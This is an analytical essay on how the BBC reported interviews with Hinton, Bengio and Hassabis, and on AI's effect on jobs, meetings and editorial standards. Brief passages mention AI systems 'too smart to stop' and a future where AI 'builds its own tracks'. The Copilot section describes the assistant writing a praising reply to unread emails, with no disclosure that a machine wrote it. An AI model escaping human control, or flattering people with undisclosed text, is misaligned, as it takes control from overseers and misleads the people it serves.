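China leads in models that anyone can download. Amazon released one called Ergo in December 2026 as an American alternative. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests, The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

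The two governments have also begun to talk about limits, which Hinton's remark did not consider. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A deal between the two countries would address the rivalry that worried Hinton without being the global governance that Kratsios rejected.

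### Hassabis on science education and code

Hassabis expects AI to become "a superpower" for creating things within ten years. He told Kleinman that studying science, technology, engineering and maths was still very important, because people with a technical background would probably have an advantage in using these systems. He also thought AI-written code would let many more people build applications, "and then maybe the key thing becomes taste and creativity and judgement".

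These predictions are in tension. If people who can't program can build software, building it becomes a less rare skill and probably a less well-paid one. A technical education could still help someone notice that a program is insecure or solves the wrong problem. But Hassabis described who would have an advantage without estimating how many people would have jobs, and trained engineers could have an edge over other applicants even if the profession shrinks.

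He was right to say "maybe", because he gave no reason why taste and judgement should stay human when programming, which also takes judgement, did not. A few years earlier, many programmers would have thought their own work was safe from automation.

Eben Upton, the founder of the computer maker Raspberry Pi, also encourages students to get technical training. He told the BBC in 2026 that people who overestimate AI may avoid technology careers and make the skills shortage worse, as Daniel reported in *AI could put people off tech jobs and hurt the economy*. Hassabis, who like Upton runs a company that needs engineers, recommends technical training for nearly the opposite reason, that AI will be so powerful.

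Karim Beguir, who runs the African AI company InstaDeep, shares Hassabis's hope that more people will build things. He told Kleinman's colleague Ed Butler in the BBC interview *Karim Beguir, co-founder of InstaDeep* that people could use AI to solve problems in their own communities and "create unprecedented wealth".

### AI in meetings

Kleinman asked about office work most directly in October 2023, when Microsoft let her try Copilot, an AI assistant built into its office software. The BBC published her first-person report as *Microsoft's new AI assistant can go to meetings for you*, and New Zealand's public broadcaster reprinted it under her name as *Microsoft's Clippy is back, kind of, and now powered by AI* (2023). She watched Copilot summarise a long chain of emails in seconds and make a slideshow in about 43 seconds, but it could not follow her request to make the slides more "colourful".

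Copilot also wrote a warm reply to the emails, praising the ideas in them, although nobody in the room had read them. Colette Stallbaumer, the head of Microsoft 365, told Kleinman that "the human is always in the mix and always in control". But the user could send the reply without reading it, and nothing in it indicated that a machine had written it. Stallbaumer said it was up to users to disclose this. Kleinman pointed out that the European Union puts the responsibility on the companies that make the tools.

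She thought Copilot would be useful but also "a formidably competitive colleague" for office workers, especially in companies looking to save money. The price supports her view, because at $30 a month Copilot pays for itself if it saves one hour a month for an employee who costs $30 an hour. That makes it easy for a company to justify buying, but saving an employee an hour a month is far less than replacing them.

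Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that people who come to feel they can't work without such a tool will be stuck when it breaks, when someone hacks it or when its owner changes the terms.

Kleinman asked Derek Snyder, the Microsoft employee who gave the demonstration, whether anyone would still bother to attend meetings. "A lot of meetings might become webinars," he joked. In May 2026 she seriously discussed the same idea with Sam Liang, who co-founded Otter.ai in 2016. He predicted in the BBC's *Sam Liang, Otter.ai CEO* (2026) that people would type less and that avatars could soon take their place in meetings.

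Liang argued that people miss part of what others say, whereas AI can "capture everything" and try to interpret everyone objectively. His claim about capture is sound, since a recording has no lapses of attention. Objective interpretation is harder, because a summary of an hour's meeting leaves out most of what people said, and choosing what to keep takes judgement. If a manager says a deadline is "probably fine", for example, the software has to record either an agreement or a doubt. It has no stake in the answer, which is an advantage over the people in the room, but it may also have no record that this manager always says "probably" when she means no.

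Otter.ai now wants to connect the meetings it records. Carey (2026), in *Otter.ai CEO Sam Liang on Conversational AI*, described a product that gathers meeting data from across an organisation into what Liang calls a knowledge graph, a growing linked record. A new employee could use it to find out why the company made a decision three years ago, and a manager could look up what someone said at the time. People who know that may say less. Liang told Carey that lawsuits were "part of doing business".

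### What the employment figures show

Most of the people who spoke to Kleinman about work were selling the technology. In her Copilot report, critics she did not name warned that such tools would cause "huge disruption" in administrative jobs. Chuck Robbins, the head of the networking company Cisco, gave a more specific warning in Islam and Smith's *AI boom will produce victors and carnage, tech boss warns*. He said that AI would change or even "eliminate" some jobs, particularly in areas like customer services.

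The figures for call centres support Robbins so far, but the fall is modest. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which suggests a link but doesn't prove one. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

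The Philippines, a centre of the industry, has not followed the pattern. Its contact centres and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to figures from the industry association that The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

The BBC wrote in its May 2023 article on Bengio that firms were "already replacing human staff with AI tools". Some firms no doubt were, but call centres, which are among the workplaces most exposed to AI, kept growing worldwide for another seven months.

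Layoff announcements look more alarming, but they leave out hiring, and employers choose which reason to give. Citing AI sounds better to investors than admitting to having hired too many people. American technology companies announced more than 123,000 job cuts in the first part of 2026, up 66% on the same period of 2025, and employers cited AI more often than any other reason, according to UC Today's *Microsoft’s President Has a Message for Graduates Anxious About AI* (2026). Entry-level jobs were among the hardest hit.

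Huang, who sells the chips that AI systems run on, told Axios that it was "complete nonsense" to claim that AI would destroy half of American jobs (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). None of these figures comes close to half, but they cover only the first few years, and the systems that companies can buy in late 2026 are far more capable than those behind most of the decline so far.

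## How the BBC presented what interviewees said

A BBC interview article contains four kinds of wording, and the interviewee is fully responsible only for the direct quotations, which should be in their own words. Paraphrases keep the meaning but change the wording. Headlines are usually paraphrases too, shortened until most of the qualifications are gone, and an editor often writes them instead of the reporter. The rest is the reporter's own explanation and comment, which the interviewee may never have heard. Bengio's dispute with the BBC began over a headline that combined one of his words with several of the BBC's.

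### The dispute over "lost"

On 31 May 2023 the BBC published its interview with Yoshua Bengio under the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". On 12 August, Bengio wrote on his website that he "never made" this statement to the BBC or anyone else in the media, and he gave the sentence he said he had actually spoken.

| Where the words appeared | What they were | Whose wording |
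|---|---|---|
| BBC headline | He "feels 'lost' over life's work" | The BBC's, apart from "lost" |
| BBC paraphrase | His life's work, which had given him direction and identity, "was no longer clear to him" | The BBC's |
| BBC quotation | "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going" | Bengio's, according to the BBC |
| Bengio's post | It is emotionally hard for insiders, "especially if like myself, you've built your career, your identity" around doing good for society and science | Bengio's, according to Bengio |

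If the BBC quoted him correctly, "lost" was his word and "over life's work" was the BBC's.

The BBC also printed the start of the sentence Bengio gives in his post, but it ended the quotation at "inside", added "the AI sector" in brackets, and left out the clause about his career and identity. The omission is odd because that clause is the best support for the headline. The reporter seems to have turned it into the paraphrase about his sense of identity.

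Bengio has a good case against the headline. People say "You could say" when they half accept a description, and his next word was "But", after which he talked about engaging with other people and encouraging them to think. Someone who saw only the headline would have imagined a man who had lost his way, whereas in the post he describes changing his mind about "something very personal", which was whether his research, by helping to bring AI up to human level, still fitted his values.

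The BBC also has a good case, because it put quotation marks around "lost" alone and so did not claim that he had spoken the whole phrase. The link to his life's work also matches what he wrote in the post. He had been a researcher since 1986, mostly without thinking about how people might misuse the results, and he now considered this wrong and short-sighted. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He found it painful to think that he and his colleagues might have contributed to something very destructive, and he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild. A reporter who heard some of this in May could reasonably have concluded that he felt lost over his life's work.

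Bengio does not mention the sentence "You could say I feel lost" in the post. He may have forgotten saying it, or he may have been objecting only to how the BBC connected the word "lost" to his work. The BBC may also have misquoted him, but this is less likely because he never says it made up the quote.

Other outlets printed the same line, but their reports don't independently confirm it. City AM's *AI 'godfather' feels 'lost' over life's work*, a Press Association report, has the words "the AI sector" in brackets at the same point as the BBC's article, so the agency's reporter almost certainly copied the quotation from the BBC.

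A full recording would settle the matter. The BBC later added a video clip to the article, with a caption that Bengio "likens his emotions to atom bomb inventors". The caption is also a paraphrase, but it suggests that he talked on camera about how it felt to have helped build something dangerous, which supports the BBC's account. Bengio does not say in his post whether he asked the BBC for a correction or received a reply.

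Although the headline fairly reflected his state of mind, it was a poor summary of the sentence it came from. "Questions his life's work" would have been nearly as short, and he could hardly have disputed it, because he wrote much the same thing himself.

The qualification disappeared as other outlets repeated the story. In Ireland, the headline of Business Post's *‘I feel lost’* dropped "You could say". Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*, kept the full quotation but put "regrets" in the headline, a word that Bengio's quoted remarks do not include. Landymore strengthened this to "wracked with regret" in *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*. "Regret" has some basis in the BBC's report that Bengio would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how fast AI would develop, but "wracked" was invented. Goldman (2026) reported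 in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that by January 2026 Bengio's new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

### What the BBC changed after publication

The article's eighth version, from at least two weeks after the first, had the same headline, but the text had changed a good deal.

In the first version, the BBC quoted Bengio on regulation, climate change and his feelings, but not on what made AI dangerous. By the seventh version, it had added his remarks about terrorists and about systems too smart to stop, placing them before the personal passage under the subheading "Bad actors". This was an improvement because readers could see what was worrying him before they read how he felt about it.

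The BBC rewrote its paraphrase to join the two passages but left the quotation underneath unchanged. In the first version Bengio "said" that his life's work was no longer clear to him, while in the later one he "admitted" that his concerns were "taking a personal toll". The new wording attributes his distress to his fears about "bad actors", but in his post he was at least as troubled by his own part in building the technology. "Admitted" also suggests that he was reluctant to talk about his feelings, which nothing in the quotation supports.

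The BBC also moved LeCun's comments, 32 minutes after the first version. They had come right after the sentence saying that not everybody in the field expects AI to be humanity's downfall. The editors put them higher up, next to Hinton's and ahead of Bengio's ideas on regulation, so more readers will have reached LeCun's view that the warnings are overblown. But the move left Luccioni alone in the passage about people who disagree, and her complaint is mainly about priorities. A reader could now think that the sceptics accept the danger and merely rank it lower, which is not LeCun's position.

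### The Hinton article

The BBC opened its article on Hinton's resignation with his warning about growing dangers. His view that the short-term benefits of AI outweigh the risks comes in the 24th of 35 paragraphs. The order is defensible, because news articles usually start with what is new, and Hinton's alarm was newer than his belief that AI is useful. But a reader who stopped halfway might well have assumed that he wanted development to stop, although he had told the BBC that it should not.

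The BBC was more careful about why Geoffrey Hinton left Google. In the headline he warns of dangers "as he quits Google", without the dangers being given as his reason for leaving, and in the fifth paragraph he says that at 75 it is time to retire.

A more serious weakness is that nobody in the article disagrees with him about the danger. LeCun appears only as a fellow winner of the Turing Award, although he had disagreed publicly. A *Scientific American* article he co-wrote four years earlier, which Pringle quotes, argued that people "dramatically overestimate" the threat of an accidental AI takeover.

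The article's last six paragraphs are the BBC's own explanation of AI. They present ChatGPT as part of the rise of AGI, which Hinton did not say. Earlier in the article, he says that chatbots are not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he can tell. Nearly two years later, Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) reported that Google still placed AGI in the future and warned that it could plausibly arrive by 2030. The BBC's description of AGI better fits generative AI, the usual name for software that produces text or images, and the writer may have confused the two terms.

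The article ends with the line that "we are on a speeding train" that may one day "start building its own tracks". Because this line closes an interview with Hinton, readers could easily attribute it to him, but it is the BBC's own. It is also gloomier than Hinton was. It implies that people may end up with no role in steering AI, whereas Hinton thought governments could and should put thought into keeping AI under control. It also leaves out the benefits he expected.

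### The Hassabis article

Kleinman and Wain's February 2026 article was headlined "Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss", which is close to Hassabis's statement that the research "needs to be done urgently". The choice of subject is more open to question, because the BBC could have led with his estimate that China might catch up within months, or with his "only one player" answer about slowing down. The call for safety research was the most flattering of the three for Hassabis, since it makes a chief executive look responsible without committing his company to anything.

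The article describes the interview as "exclusive", meaning that no other outlet took part in that conversation with Hassabis. The label does not mean that he told the BBC anything he had not said elsewhere.

Some of the paraphrases blur what Hassabis meant. Kleinman and Wain wrote that he said "the industry" wanted smart regulation, which leaves it unclear whether he was speaking for himself, his competitors or both. They also wrote that he "admitted" Google DeepMind doesn't "always get things right", but he finished the sentence with "we get it more correct than most", which is closer to a boast. The article has no response from anyone outside the company.

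The American position appears in the article's fourth paragraph and again further down. It makes sense there because it follows the calls at the summit for more global governance. A copy of Kleinman and Wain's entry in the BBC's news feed shows that the summary under the headline left those calls out, beginning with "But" and going straight to the American rejection of global governance. Anyone who read only the headline and summary would have thought that Kratsios was answering Hassabis, whose quoted remarks were about research and regulation and did not mention global governance.

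Foreign outlets placed the American objection differently. In Bangladesh, The Daily Ittefaq's *Google AI boss for urgent research to tackle AI threats* (2026) reproduced the BBC's opening almost word for word, so the objection stayed near the top. Malay Mail, which received the story through Turkish and Malaysian news agencies, moved the objection to the end. Its version kept the call for research, smart regulation and the two threats, but dropped China, science education and AI-written code.

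The agencies' rewording also changed one of Hassabis's points. He had told the BBC that keeping up with AI was "the hard thing" for regulators. Malay Mail, which called the interview exclusive, has him acknowledging that regulators "are struggling" to match AI's speed, which judges their performance rather than the difficulty of the job.

### The BBC's editorial standards

The regulator Ofcom enforces the Broadcasting Code for television and radio. The BBC's Editorial Guidelines incorporate the code's requirements and go further in some areas, according to Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026). The code requires news to have "due accuracy" and "due impartiality", and requires broadcasters to correct significant mistakes quickly (Ofcom, 2019). "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a reporter does not have to include every argument.

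The BBC's 2019 guidelines applied to the Hinton and Bengio articles. A new edition took effect on 1 September 2025, before the Hassabis interview, and placed impartiality ahead of accuracy, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

By these standards the passage on AGI is the clearest failure in the three articles. It is a factual statement in the BBC's own voice, it was wrong by the usual definitions, and it is still in the BBC's stored copy. The speeding train is a lesser problem, one of impartiality. A BBC specialist may give a professional judgement, but readers should be able to tell it apart from the interview, and the Hinton article doesn't label it.

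The Bengio headline is probably acceptable if the quotation is genuine, because readers could find his full remark a few paragraphs down. But after he publicly denied the statement, the BBC could easily have added a line noting his objection.

When the BBC published these articles, Ofcom could only give non-binding opinions on BBC online articles, and complainants had to go to the BBC first. Ofcom has given such an opinion in a dispute over words before. In December 2021 the BBC reported that a recording of an antisemitic attack on a bus in London included anti-Muslim slurs from inside the bus. Ofcom's *BBC News Online and BBC London News* gave the opinion that the online article had failed to meet the BBC's guidelines on accuracy and impartiality.

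In July 2026 Ofcom proposed a binding code for the BBC's online material. As drafted, the code would apply to news articles like these three but not to World Service content such as Kleinman's interview with Liang.

### Whom reporters quote about AI

An article can quote everyone accurately and still mislead if the reporter spoke mostly to people on one side. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that 33% of the unique sources came from industry, almost twice the share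 from universities.

That makes industry the largest group of sources but not a majority. The study also predates ChatGPT, so it shows how British outlets covered AI before the subject became a daily story.

The Hassabis article fits the old pattern. Of the five people whose views Kleinman and Wain report, two run AI companies, three work in government and none works at a university. Kleinman's "doom prepping" feature does not fit the pattern, because she gave much of the space to two professors, Hall and Lawrence. Two articles are too few to show a habit.

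Counting sources by employer also doesn't reliably show the balance of views. Luccioni works for an AI company and would count as industry, yet she was the main critic of the industry's warnings in the Bengio article. Bengio would count as an academic, but he agreed with Hassabis and Altman on the risk of extinction.

A newer study covers only the BBC, though it does not count sources. Leotescu (2026), in *Media Representations of AI*, collected 60 articles published in the AI section of the BBC's website in December 2023 and January 2024. The largest group, 23 articles, was about research and development and included many hopeful stories about hospitals. Six articles were about regulation and five about jobs. Warnings like Hinton's and Bengio's were therefore not typical of what the BBC published about AI that winter.

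Leotescu also read some of the highest-rated comments under the articles, where readers were quick to consider who was speaking. Under a story headlined "Nvidia boss Jensen Huang confident about AI safety", one reader suggested the headline "Man who stands to profit hugely from AI says no problem with AI" instead.
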